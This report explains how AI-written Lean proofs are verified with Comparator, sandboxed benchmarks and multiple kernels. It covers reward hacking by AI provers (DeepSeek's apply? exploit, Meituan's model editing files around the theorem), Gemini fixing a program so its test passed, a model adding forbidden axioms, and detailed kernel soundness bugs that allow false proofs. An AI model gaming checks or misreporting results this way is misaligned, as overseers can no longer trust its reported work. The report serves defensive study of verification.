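The design had a small gap when Böving first explained it in October 2025. Rute (2025), in *FRO's new verifier*, had asked how the tool would work, and Myers asked whether a solution could include its own altered version of Lean's most basic library. Böving replied that Comparator would detect changes to anything the challenge used, but that an author could in principle change a part the challenge didn't mention. This matters because the kernel treats some of the library's definitions specially. According to the current documentation, the comparison always includes those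 definitions.

Rute also listed tricks that people already knew. One was to crash Lean at the right moment, so that a theorem never reaches the compiled file and neither Lean nor `lean4checker` finds anything wrong. Comparator looks for the theorem by name, so the check fails if the theorem is missing. Another was to exploit a bug in `#print axioms` that hid axioms from the list. Comparator doesn't use that command and searches the exported text itself. Native evaluation remains as risky as before if the judge permits its axioms.

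The checking logic, excluding its protective layers, was only 176 lines long at that time. With Mathlib already compiled, one run on a proof of an Erdős problem took 20 seconds on one processor core, mostly spent building, exporting and reading.

### A small challenge from start to verdict

In December 2025 Rute (2025), in *Does anyone use Comparator?*, asked whether people were using the tool. Few were, and Hanson asked for an example of how to set it up. Böving posted a complete project. Its challenge file contains one line:

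`theorem mp : ∀ (P Q : Prop), P → (P → Q) → Q := sorry`

This states that for any propositions P and Q, if P holds and P implies Q, then Q holds. The solution file repeats the statement and replaces `sorry` with a proof term:

`fun _ _ hp hpq => hpq hp`

The term takes a proof `hp` of P and a proof `hpq` that P implies Q. It applies the second to the first, which gives a proof of Q. The configuration file has four entries:

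| Setting | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `challenge_module` | `Challenge` | the judge's file |
| `solution_module` | `Solution` | the author's file |
| `theorem_names` | `mp` | the theorems to compare |
| `permitted_axioms` | `propext`, `Quot.sound`, `Classical.choice` | the only axioms allowed |

When the judge starts Comparator, Lean first warns that the challenge file uses `sorry`, as expected. Comparator exports both files and finds that the two versions of `mp` have identical statements. The proof uses no axioms, so it stays within the permitted list. The kernel then computes the type of the proof term. Since `hpq` is a function from proofs of P to proofs of Q, `hpq hp` has type Q, and the type of the whole term matches the statement. The command succeeds, which means that the solution proves the statement in the challenge file, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel.

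Three dishonest versions show what each comparison is for. An ordinary build would accept all three, with a warning for the second.

| Change to the solution | Where it fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The statement ends in P instead of Q, and the proof returns `hp` | statement comparison | the theorem is true and proved, but it is a different theorem |
| The statement is right, but the proof is `sorry` | axiom search | `sorryAx` is not permitted |
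| The statement is right, and a metaprogram inserts a proof that returns `hp` without a kernel check | kernel replay | `hp` proves P, and the statement requires Q |

A run can also fail for reasons unrelated to the proof. Hanson's first attempts stopped with an error about an incompatible file. Using the same release candidate of Lean for the project, Comparator and `lean4export` did not fix the error, but using an older version of Lean did. Kim Morrison then arranged for every new version of Lean to have matching releases of Comparator and `lean4export`.

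### What the judge still has to ensure

Comparator's guarantee holds only if the judge controls or trusts the challenge file, everything it imports and the project's build settings, and doesn't run Comparator from a privileged account. The sandbox must also be secure, but its current version has a vulnerability. The developers recommend a particular start command to guard against it until a new version of Linux fixes the cause. A judge who can get the compiled solution from elsewhere doesn't need the sandbox for the build, because Comparator won't build the solution again.

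Comparator also can't evaluate what an author writes in the blanks in a challenge, so the documentation requires an additional check, possibly by a person, for each one.

Another condition is that nobody has compiled the solution on the judge's computer before, since its code could have edited the challenge file. Boris Alexeev, who uses AI to work on Erdős problems, found this hard to reconcile with normal practice, because people compile a solution many times while writing it. Rute replied that they can compile as often as they like if the challenge file is stored somewhere safe. For the strictest check, the judge then brings the two files together on a fresh machine. In December 2025, Rute also thought that violating the condition would matter little in practice, since such an attack was beyond the AI systems available at the time and almost all Lean users. AI systems have since found faults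 in the kernel itself, so it is harder to assume that they lack the skill.

Many proofs arrive without a challenge file. Rute raised the idea of extracting one automatically from the solution, but Böving regarded this as a trap, because Comparator treats the challenge file as fully trusted and this one would come from an untrusted source. For theorems that are easy to state, Rute then suggested that the judge write the statement independently and use the author's theorem to prove it. This should be easy if the two statements agree and will probably fail if they don't.

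The tool is too slow for reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for correct answers, because the checker has to judge huge numbers of proofs while expensive processors wait. Jannis Limperg asked for an option to trust a compiled copy of Mathlib. Rute supported a fast tool because weak checks during training could teach a model to cheat. For example, a model that learns that the kernel rejected its proof might turn the kernel off. Böving did not want a fast mode in Comparator itself, because people would no longer know what passing the check meant. Niels Voss asked that any fast version at least have a different name.

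### Rechecking very large projects

For a whole project, a judge can use `lake check`, the export-and-recheck command that Lean has included since October 2026. Running `lake check --paranoid` also runs the four additional kernels. De Moura writes that it also uses a version of the official kernel with a hardened memory allocator, the component that assigns memory to a program. If something corrupts the memory, this version stops instead of silently giving a wrong answer.

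Additional kernels are useful because exporting a proof doesn't protect against every kernel bug. In their release notes, Lean's developers divide recent kernel bugs into two groups. Only a metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel can exploit the first group, so an exported proof can't use them. Bugs in the second group still work after export and could make Comparator give the wrong result too, unless the judge has turned on an external checker such as nanoda.

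`lake check` establishes that the kernels accept what a project contains. Comparator is still needed to check that the project's theorems match the judge's statement. The AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis went through both kinds of check. On the day the proof was released, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published the results of a long series of tests in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He ran them with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

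All 175,187 modules (single Lean files) in the proof compiled. The five main theorems used only the three standard axioms, and a replay of every module produced no rejections. Sutherland also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte, which rules out altered definitions in the library. nanoda accepted the exported proof after nearly 28 minutes. The Comparator run was still going when Sutherland last updated the page that evening, but con-leche, one of the additional kernels, had used its own matching function to confirm that the statements of all five theorems matched the challenge. Claude helped write the proof and also ran these tests, but the tests are programs with fixed rules that anyone with a large enough computer can run again.

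Even larger projects will need new methods. De Moura mentions a project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and writes that the current way of using external kernels does not scale to those sizes. The Lean FRO is working on a binary export format and on checkers that can recheck only what has changed. Switching from text to binary need not bring back the problem that Hanson found. Comparator was safe because it built each expression afresh from the data, and it could do the same with binary data that it validates.

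### How OEIS Open separates the agent from the verdict

A benchmark that gives AI agents open problems has to run these checks thousands of times without a person watching. *OEIS OPEN* (Adamczewski, 2026) describes one such benchmark, from the research group Epoch AI, with 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences stated in Lean. An agent succeeds by proving a conjecture or its negation. The agents can run any command on their own machine, so they could tamper with Mathlib, Lean itself or the file that states the problem.

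Adamczewski therefore divides every attempt among three containers, which are isolated environments on a computer, and none of them has network access. The agent works in the first. Only the source text of its proof moves on to the second, which has a clean copy of Lean and compiles the proof. The third receives the compiled file, compiles its own copy of the statement and runs SafeVerify on the pair. Adamczewski lists six kinds of attack that this design defeats:

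| Attack | Defence |
|---|---|
| Tampering with the agent's own copy of Lean or Mathlib | only the source text leaves the agent's container |
| Running malicious code during compilation | the verdict comes from a different container |
| Proving a different statement | SafeVerify compares the proof with the benchmark's own copy |
| Changing a definition that the statement uses | definitions must be identical unless the benchmark left them blank |
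| Adding an axiom or leaving a `sorry` | only the three standard axioms are permitted |
| Bypassing the kernel, by a metaprogram or by native evaluation | SafeVerify replays every submitted declaration, and native evaluation adds an axiom that is not permitted |

This list does not include crafted compiled files. The third container loads an `.olean` file that the agent's code helped produce, which is the route Böving warned about in January. SafeVerify's fix stops Hanson's version of the trick, but not every malformed file. Adamczewski names Lean's kernel, SafeVerify and container isolation as the parts users still have to trust.

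As a cross-check, Adamczewski ran Comparator on all submissions from one model, Claude Opus 4.8. SafeVerify had accepted solutions to 147 of the 492 conjectures. Comparator did not confirm five of these, which Adamczewski attributes to an unusual defect in the Lean statements of those conjectures. Comparator also accepted two proofs that had been rejected only because SafeVerify ran out of resources, bringing the total to 144. Future versions of the benchmark will use Comparator.

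## How AI provers have passed checks without a proof

Strict tools such as Comparator are useful partly because language models have passed weaker checks without a proof. The usual way of training these models encourages them to do this.

### Why training rewards a checker's flaws

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that scored well. Formal proof suits this method because the checker can do the scoring. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement. In each iteration, the model wrote 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 problems. A proof scored 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise.

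This score is the same for a valid proof and a text that the check accepts by mistake. Suppose a model works on hard problems and an honest attempt succeeds 2% of the time. At first, one attempt in a thousand happens to trigger a flaw in the check, and such an attempt always passes. After each round of 10,000 attempts, we retrain the model to imitate the accepted ones, so the exploit's share of attempts in the next round equals its share of accepted attempts in this one.

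| Round | Attempts with the exploit | Real proofs | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 200 | 210 |
| 2 | 477 | 190 | 667 |
| 3 | 7,145 | 57 | 7,202 |
| 4 | 9,921 | 2 | 9,923 |

The odds that an attempt uses the exploit rise 50-fold each round, because the exploit passes 50 times as often as an honest attempt. If honest attempts succeeded 90% of the time, the factor would be only about 1.1, so exploits spread fastest on problems the model can't solve. The pass rate climbs from 2% to 99% while real proofs almost disappear, which someone watching only the pass rate wouldn't see. Actual training changes a model more gradually and also improves its honest ability, but it favors exploits for the same reason.

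An exploit has to occur by chance before training can reinforce it. With 8,192 attempts per iteration, as in DeepSeek's training, an exploit that occurs once in a million attempts will turn up about once every 120 iterations. When training reinforces it, the result is called reward hacking. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, stresses that the term doesn't imply a devious, conscious plan, since random trial and repetition are enough. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes looking for flaws in the checker before training, by giving it many unusual inputs. Its experiments involve checkers for program code and software commands, but the idea applies equally to Lean.

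### DeepSeek-Prover-V2

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 at the end of April 2025, in a large version with 671 billion parameters and a small one with 7 billion. Ren and colleagues reported that the large model solved 49 problems on PutnamBench, a set of 658 problems from an American undergraduate competition. This was far more than any earlier system, and they reported that the small model solved 13 problems that the large one didn't. They presented this as "skill discovery" through reinforcement learning, because the small model often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function about the sizes of sets that the large model didn't use. They printed two of the small model's proofs in an appendix.

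The next day a user, Wang Jingting, questioned those two proofs in *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum. Both relied on `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library and prints suggestions, and their other steps proved almost nothing. If `apply?` finds nothing that completes the proof, it fills the gap with `sorry`. Other users searched DeepSeek's published solutions to miniF2F, a set of 488 mostly school-level competition problems, and found one more proof of this kind.

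Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced the cause. Lean hides some error messages if they involve a gap that it has already reported. In the version DeepSeek used, `apply?` marked its gap as reported without reporting it. If the proof also contained a certain other error, Lean hid that message too. The user then saw no error or warning, even though Lean had stopped before adding the theorem to the environment.

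Kim Morrison, who helps develop Lean, classed this as a user-interface bug, not a soundness bug, because no later proof could use the missing theorem. But the editor and an ordinary build showed nothing wrong, and `lean4checker` missed it because it only rechecks theorems that are present. DeepSeek's pipeline apparently relied on warning messages. It didn't check at the end that the theorem existed, which a user can do by looking it up by name in Lean. Lean 4.13 had already fixed this form of the bug, and version 4.20 fixed a related one.

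People on the forum disagreed about whether the model had learned to use the fault. Zhu first thought it was a coincidence, but then noticed that `Cardinal.toNat` helped to trigger it, which offered an explanation for why the small model used such an obscure function so often. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous version of the model, had not seen `apply?` in that version's proofs. Rute objected that a trick that could "solve" anything should have appeared much more often. Another user replied that training had probably not gone on long enough for that. The example above shows how this could happen, since real proofs still outnumber exploits among the accepted ones in round 1.

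| Result | First reported | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench, large model | 49 of 658 | 47 of 657 |
| PutnamBench, extra problems from the small model | 13 | the revised paper says that several relied on the fault |
| miniF2F validation problems, one algebra category | 18 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| miniF2F test problems, large model | 88.9% | 88.9% |

The large model's PutnamBench score fell instead because two of the benchmark's statements contained mistakes that made the problems much easier. George Tsoukalas, who verifies results for the benchmark, ran all 49 proofs through SafeVerify, and they all passed. In *What are all the checks in Mathlib* (Rute, 2025), Morrison had expected DeepSeek to retract the paper, while Rute thought a major edit would be enough. The later checks support Rute, since the main results survived. The revised paper attributes the behaviour to the small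 model alone, but the missing algebra solution comes from a table of the large model's results, which suggests that the large model had used the fault at least once.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) also counts at least three affected proofs. It concludes that provers will exploit any verification loophole that increases their reward, but three proofs are weak evidence for such a general claim.

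### A training run at Meituan

The Chinese technology company Meituan has published better evidence from training its own model. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 560-billion-parameter model to write Lean proofs. Around step 80 of reinforcement learning, its pass rate on the training problems jumped, so they investigated. They found that the model had learned to cheat by editing the parts of the file around the target theorem. Their check allowed this because it required only that the file compile and that the theorem itself be unchanged.

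They wrote a program that parses each Lean file and looks for known kinds of cheating, added it to the reward, and resumed training from step 80. They then tested a model trained with the old reward and one trained with the new reward on 1,024 training problems:

| Requirement | Old reward (step 100) | New reward (step 96) |
|---|---|---|
| The file compiles | 1,003 | 715 |
| It also states the right theorem | 999 | 702 |
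| It also passes the new inspection | 286 | 499 |

With the old reward, the inspection rejected 713 of the 999 apparently correct solutions. The repaired reward lowered the apparent pass rate from 98% to 69% but produced far more solutions that passed the strictest check. The inspection still rejected 203 of the 702 apparently correct solutions, and some of the remaining 499 could contain a trick that the program doesn't detect.

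This is strong evidence that the reward caused the cheating, because the two runs started from the same point and differed mainly in the check. The pass rate also surged much as it did in the numerical example.

### Solutions that compiled but failed SafeVerify

Ordinary users see a milder version of the problem. Patel (2025), in *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, gave coding agents problems from several benchmarks and compared the number of solutions that compiled without `sorry` with the number that passed SafeVerify:

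| Agent and model | Compiled | Passed SafeVerify | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 234 | 203 | 31 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1-codex | 92 | 90 | 2 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 39 | 6 |

In total, 39 of 371 solutions (about 11%) failed. The models may not have worked on the same problems, so the table doesn't show which is most reliable. These models are also a year old.

Most of the failures came from native evaluation. Many uses of it were harmless, such as computing that the greatest common divisor of 90 and 92 is 2, but one solution settled an entire Putnam problem by having the computer go through every case. Sonnet 4.5 also occasionally added axioms after Patel had told it not to.

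### Slips, altered problems and evasion

A failed check doesn't show why the solution failed. Patel's native evaluations look like honest mistakes, since Patel hadn't forbidden the method or even heard of it before. The brute-force Putnam solution included a comment saying that it checked the count by exhaustive computation, so the method wasn't hidden. Adding an axiom against instructions is more serious, but it could still be a failure to follow instructions rather than an attempt to fool the checker.

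When an AI alters the problem instead, the result can look perfect. The essay *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes giving an early version of Google's Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting program and asking it to write a test. Gemini corrected the program, ran the test on the corrected version and reported that it passed. It may have been trying to help, but the user would have learned nothing about the original fault. Comparing the result with the original catches such a change, whatever the reason for it.

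A prover can also benefit from the judge's mistake. The revised DeepSeek paper includes a problem, taken from another benchmark, whose assumptions contradicted each other. The model used the contradiction to give a valid proof of the faulty statement.

To call something deliberate evasion, one would want evidence that the model acted in order to get past the check. Some evidence is easy to collect:

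- **Instructions.** Breaking a rule that the prompt stated is more suspicious than breaking one it didn't mention.
- **Disclosure.** A model that describes its shortcut openly probably isn't trying to hide it.
- **Pattern.** Slips should be scattered across problems. A learned exploit should recur, mostly where honest attempts fail.
- **Training history.** If a behaviour grows under a flawed reward and shrinks after a repair, as at Meituan, the reward probably caused it. This still doesn't establish a plan.
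- **Written reasoning.** A model might discuss the checker while it works. DeepSeek's small model solved its 13 extra problems in a mode without written reasoning, so this evidence doesn't exist for them.

One could also give a model the same problems in two runs and warn it in only one of them that a stricter check will follow. If the model took shortcuts only in the run without the warning, that would suggest that it takes the check into account.

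Leonardo de Moura has said that AI systems trained on Lean sometimes exploit implementation bugs. In Breitner's experience, agents don't exploit soundness bugs unprompted. These can both be true because most of Lean's implementation lies outside the kernel. DeepSeek's model exploited a fault in error reporting, and Meituan's exploited the company's own check. Neither case shows that a model defeated the kernel or intended to deceive anyone.

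### A bet on how long a false proof could last

In September 2026 two formal-methods practitioners, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether a future exploit would fool experts. Max has worked with formal methods for about eight years but isn't a Lean specialist. Thomas writes and reviews Lean metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library. Max wins if all of the following happen within a year:

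1. Someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof, for example of an important result, and it passes Comparator.
2. At least two experienced Lean programmers spend some time examining and discussing it on the community's forum.
3. It takes them at least 48 hours to discover that the proof is flawed, either because it exploits a bug or vulnerability in Lean or because the formal statement is subtly wrong.

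Both sides of the bet expect people to find more soundness bugs in Lean, and both expect some capable model to cheat. They disagree about whether experts would notice quickly.

Max argues that companies have a strong financial reason to train models on machine-checkable problems, and that theorem proving is the best source of them. Reinforcement learning has repeatedly produced models that cheat, and there is no reason for Lean to be an exception. A model rewarded in training for getting past both the kernel and the laboratory's monitoring could probably fool many people too. Max also draws on experience in computer security, where attackers often break assumptions that nobody thought to question. In the Rowhammer attack, for example, a program changes data it has no permission to touch by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory cells. A harmless-looking Lean tactic might corrupt memory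 in a similarly obscure way. Reviewers may not help much, because deliberately confusing code is hard for people to read and hidden instructions can mislead an AI reviewer.

Thomas replies that an exploit has to pass far more than one check. Experts can use Lean's metaprogramming to examine a suspicious proof in many ways, and exploits tend to be brittle. Thomas's example is the false Collatz disproof, which a person knowingly published. If someone writes its faulty declaration as ordinary source code, the elaborator rejects it before it reaches the kernel. Code that interferes with Lean also has to call unusual functions, which a text search can often find. Experts can also load Comparator's exported text into a fresh copy of Lean and study the proof there. Lean has a limited number of places to hide an exploit, and the community collectively understands almost all of them.

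Thomas worries most about a small exploit buried in an enormous proof, since a language model can produce 100 million lines. Thomas admits having thought less about errors in the trusted statement.

Those errors seem to be Max's best chance. Thomas's methods are good at exposing strange code, but a definition that is slightly too loose is ordinary code, and every kernel will accept it. When a theorem depends on thousands of lines of new definitions, as Axiom's classification of finite simple groups does, 48 hours is not long to find such an error. There is much less opportunity for such an error in a result that needs only Mathlib's existing definitions, such as the Riemann hypothesis. Thomas's position against kernel exploits has become stronger since the bet began, because Lean has included additional kernels since October.

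The bet runs until September 2027. Only flaws that someone finds can count, so if a proof were false but nobody had exposed it by then, Thomas would appear to have won.

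## When the checker is wrong: soundness bugs found in 2026

DeepSeek's and Meituan's models got past the checks around Lean's kernel, not the kernel itself. In 2026 people also used AI systems to attack kernels directly, looking for soundness bugs, which are faults that let a checker accept a proof of a false statement. Lean's developers fixed such bugs in four releases between July 22 and August 21.

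### Stérin's search in March

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, search several kernels for proofs of False. It found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda and one in lean4lean, a checker for Lean that Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean. It found none in Lean's official kernel. This kind of search suits an AI agent because an attempt succeeds when the kernel accepts the proof of False, so nobody has to judge the result.

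The kernels can't be ranked by these counts. Stérin cautioned that experts gave better tips for the Rocq search. One model, with the help it had, found nothing in Lean's official kernel, but the events of July showed that the kernel had at least one serious bug at the time.

### A stray variable

Patrick Hulin found the first of the July bugs with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. It involved temporary variables that the kernel uses while checking the inside of a function. None should be left over when the kernel finishes, because they have no definite meaning outside that function. The kernel checked for leftover variables in definitions and theorems, but not in opaque declarations, which are definitions whose content Lean hides from later proofs. The fix applied the same check to opaque declarations.

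The Lean Language Reference's July 22 release notes, *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), describe the danger as limited. Only a metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a false theorem accepted. The bug did not affect Comparator, a tool that exports a proof as text before checking it, presumably because the exported text cannot represent a temporary variable.

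### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that repeatedly changes a positive whole number, halving it if it is even and otherwise tripling it and adding one. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and extensive testing has found no exception.

On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry`, and its axiom list was empty. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan traced the proof to a bug in Lean's kernel, reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug. According to de Moura, Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later. Breitner reviewed the fix and suggested improvements, and a patched version of Lean came out the same day.

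The bug was in the kernel's treatment of nested inductive types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of trees. The kernel doesn't check such a declaration directly:

1. It makes an auxiliary copy of the container type, specialised to this use. For the tree, the copy is a type of lists that can hold only trees.
2. The tree and the copy now refer to each other but no longer involve nesting, so the kernel can check them as ordinary inductive types.
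3. Some containers take an argument that none of their values use. For example, a "labelled list" might take a label that appears in the name of the type but is not stored in any list. This is called a phantom parameter.
4. Whatever the author supplied for a phantom parameter disappears when the kernel makes the copy. The kernel checked only the copy, so it never checked that argument.

An author could therefore put an expression that violates the typing rules there and use the resulting declaration to derive False. The fix makes the kernel check these arguments too. A follow-up change makes the kernel reject any declaration in which the new type occurs with parameters different from its own.

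Ordinary Lean source code could not trigger the bug, because the elaborator checks the arguments before it passes a declaration on. A metaprogram had to send the declaration straight to the kernel. Exporting the proof didn't help this time, because the faulty declaration can be written out as text and read back in, and the official kernel then makes the same mistake. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) therefore warned that the bug could get past Comparator.

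*Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), an advisory sent to a software security mailing list, lists every earlier version of Lean 4 as affected. The bug was therefore already there when Stérin searched the official kernel and found nothing. Jonathan Brossard also built a separate demonstration that "proved" 0 = 1, and it too passed a replay through the kernel.

The advisory is mainly about the consequences for software. The highest level of Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products, requires a mathematical proof that a design matches its specification. Brossard argued that anyone who had used Lean for such a proof could not rely on the proof until they had rechecked it with a repaired kernel. The advisory names no certified product that depended on Lean. It also notes that the Lean project had no private channel for reporting vulnerabilities.

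### Why nanoda accepted the same proof

Kumar's proof also passed nanoda, the main independent checker for Lean, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, because it checked the argument that the official kernel skipped. But the week-old version that accepted the proof had an unrelated bug.

That fault involved projections. A projection is an expression that reads one field of a record, such as the second half of a pair, and it names the type of record it reads from. The old version of nanoda did not check this name. The proof was invalid, but the old nanoda accepted the one expression that the official kernel never inspected.

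Jeremy Chen reported the nanoda fault, and Bailey's project fixed it, a week before anyone reported the kernel bug. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Breitner suggested instead that both faults were found in the same month because models strong enough to find them had become available. If the model did use the report, fixing one checker helped an attacker fool everybody who had not yet installed the fix.

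In March, one could still claim that at least one independent kernel had caught each bug. The Collatz proof weakens that claim but doesn't quite refute it. An up-to-date nanoda rejects the proof, but the copy people ran did not. lean4lean also missed the bug, because Carneiro had modelled its treatment of inductive types on the official kernel and copied the mistake. His project aims to prove that lean4lean follows Lean's rules, and de Moura expects that finishing the proof for inductive types would have exposed the bug.

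Paulson cited this case when arguing against stored proofs, as described earlier. De Moura argued that independent checkers still work, since the attack needed a different bug in each of two programs, but that users must keep both up to date. Comparator's online service now runs nanoda by default and updates it daily.

### The bug hunt with OpenAI

After the Collatz case, OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam helped Lean's developers search for further faults. The first round, in which nanoda caught every mistake, led to six repairs. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), three fixed soundness bugs, one fixed a possible soundness bug, and two fixed faults not known to allow a false proof.

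Only one of the three bugs could get past Comparator when Comparator used the official kernel alone. It involved universe levels, the numbering that keeps Lean's types from containing themselves. Propositions have the lowest level, and special rules apply to them. A level can be an expression containing variables, and the kernel failed to recognise some expressions that can equal this lowest level. Another bug was a name clash. The kernel gives its auxiliary copies names containing `_nested`, and nothing prevented an author from using such a name. The kernel now rejects author-chosen names of this kind.

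OpenAI's internal models then found three more ways to prove False. Lean's developers released the fixes on August 21 and, as de Moura mentions, published a second postmortem about the search on August 24.

**The result of an equality check could depend on earlier checks.** As described earlier, the kernel's test for equality by computation can confirm that X equals Y and that Y equals Z, yet fail to confirm that X equals Z. To save time, the kernel stored its results by grouping expressions it had found equal. Confirming the first two equalities put X and Z in the same group, so the kernel then confirmed that X equals Z, which it would otherwise have failed to do.

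This could cause harm even though each "yes" was correct. The kernel generates an induction principle for every inductive type, consisting of the principle's type and a set of rules for computing with it. If the same check gives different results while the kernel generates these two parts, they may be incompatible. An OpenAI agent used this to produce two different proofs of False, both of which nanoda rejected.

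The repair makes the kernel store only the exact pairs it has compared. The kernel also used to install its generated principles without rechecking them. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), it now checks that each computation rule produces a result of the type specified in the principle.

**A question left undecided.** Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it must not let anyone extract data from a proof. A small example shows why:

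1. The proposition "there is a natural number" has one proof that offers 0 as the example and another that offers 1.
2. Lean counts these two proofs as equal.
3. If a function could read the number out of a proof, it would have to give equal results for equal proofs, and so 0 would equal 1.

The kernel has a guard against this, which applies whenever an expression is a proof of a proposition. To check whether it is, the kernel computes the expression's type and simplifies it. For some malformed expressions, the simplification got stuck. The kernel then treated the type as not a proposition and skipped the guard, when it should have rejected the expression. It now raises an error. The developers had to fix the same mistake in another file, which contained its own copy of the old check.

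nanoda accepted a false proof based on this bug. The developers believe that lean4lean does not have it. Each of the two external checkers therefore missed a bug that the other was apparently free of: lean4lean had the Collatz bug, and nanoda had this one. Of the claim from March, what remains is that for each of these bugs some independent kernel was probably unaffected. A judge who had picked just one of them could still have been fooled.

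The third route was a counter overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that manages memory for Lean programs and for the official kernel. The runtime counts the references to each object in memory and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The counter has 32 bits, so billions of references could overflow it, and the runtime could then free an object that was still in use. The kernel would go on reading that memory after it held something else. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, this was enough to prove False. The runtime now never frees an object whose counter overflows. nanoda doesn't use Lean's runtime, so the bug didn't affect it.

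All three attacks require a deliberately constructed input. For this reason, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) says they matter for proofs from an untrusted source and not for people who only build their own code. They give no particular reason to doubt the theorems in Mathlib, whose authors were not trying to break the kernel. Imported packages do pose a risk, because Lean runs their metaprograms during the build. Brossard compares this risk to a software supply-chain attack.

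### Faults outside the kernel

The kernel also depends on GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with large numbers. Versions before 6.3.0 have bugs that can make Lean accept false results in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases had been using version 6.1.2. Lean now requires the newer version. The kernel also does not compute numbers larger than 128 megabytes (over 300 million digits), which keeps GMP within the range of sizes where it has been used most.

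A fault in the runtime had already turned up in April. Gopinathan, who later traced the Collatz bug, used Claude to test a Lean program that reads ZIP files and whose code had been proved correct. The tests ran the program on unusual inputs. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the results. In 105 million runs, the program's own code produced no memory errors. Both bugs Gopinathan found were outside the part that the proofs cover.

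*log who watches the watchers*, on kirancodes.me, describes a bug in the Lean 4 runtime's function for reading from a file. The function set aside memory for the requested number of bytes plus a little extra for bookkeeping, without checking whether the sum was too large for the computer to represent. For a gigantic request, the sum wrapped round to a tiny number, so the function set aside 23 bytes and then allowed far more data to be written there. Every version of Lean 4 up to that time had the bug, and the function that supplies random bytes had the same one.

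This was not a soundness bug, and the test results are good evidence that the proofs are valuable. But a theorem about a program assumes that whatever runs the program behaves as expected. Trusting the kernel requires the same assumption. The overflowing counter in August showed that a memory error underneath the kernel can lead it to accept a false theorem.

The security company Trail of Bits found a different kind of fault while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes the fault, which is in a function that cuts a piece out of a text. By its logical definition, the function should return an empty text when asked for a piece at an extremely distant position, but the compiled version returned the whole text.

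Mismatches like this make native evaluation risky. A proof could use both versions to show that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Trail of Bits used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean's editor displayed blue check marks for the proof.

Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory error about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch after five days. Both fixes are in Lean 4.34. A judge who permits only the three standard axioms would have rejected the false proof, because its axiom list included a fourth, which Lean adds for native evaluation.

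### Which layer would have caught each fault

Exporting a proof protects against some of these faults, and most of the others require checking the proof with a second kernel. If the fault is in the runtime or the arithmetic library, the second kernel must not use that runtime or library.

| Fault | Location | What stops a false proof |
|---|---|---|
| Stray variable in an opaque declaration | kernel | exporting the proof |
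| Clash with the kernel's `_nested` names | kernel | exporting the proof, or nanoda |
| Unchecked phantom parameter (Collatz) | kernel | current nanoda, but not lean4lean |
| Unrecognised level of propositions | kernel | nanoda |
| Equality that depended on earlier questions | kernel | nanoda |
| Undecided whether something is a proposition | kernel | probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
| Overflowing reference counter | runtime | a kernel that doesn't use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda |
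| Errors in old versions of GMP | arithmetic library | a kernel that doesn't use GMP |
| Text-slicing mismatch | compiled code | the list of permitted axioms |

The table covers false proofs, so it leaves out the file-reading fault. For that one, the effective layer was testing the finished program.

No single layer stops every fault in the table, and the table lists only faults that somebody found and reported. Comparator with the official kernel and nanoda, both at their July versions, would have accepted a proof based on the undecided-proposition bug. In the discussion of the Collatz bug, de Moura predicted that "this is going to keep happening" because AI systems are so good at exploiting such bugs. Lean's developers have since added verified kernels (described in the next section) and begun to simplify the official one.

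### The proposal to restrict metaprograms

During the discussion of the Collatz bug, someone suggested removing metaprogramming from Lean, or restricting it enough to prevent such attacks. The case for this is that Hulin's bug, the Collatz bug and the mistakes from the first round of the OpenAI hunt were all reachable only through metaprograms. If people could have written only ordinary source code, the elaborator would have stopped all of those attacks before they reached the kernel.

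De Moura called the suggestion misguided because an attacker can bypass the elaborator, for example by writing a compiled `.olean` file directly or changing the computer's memory. If the kernel were safe only because the elaborator filters out bad declarations, the elaborator would become part of the trusted base.

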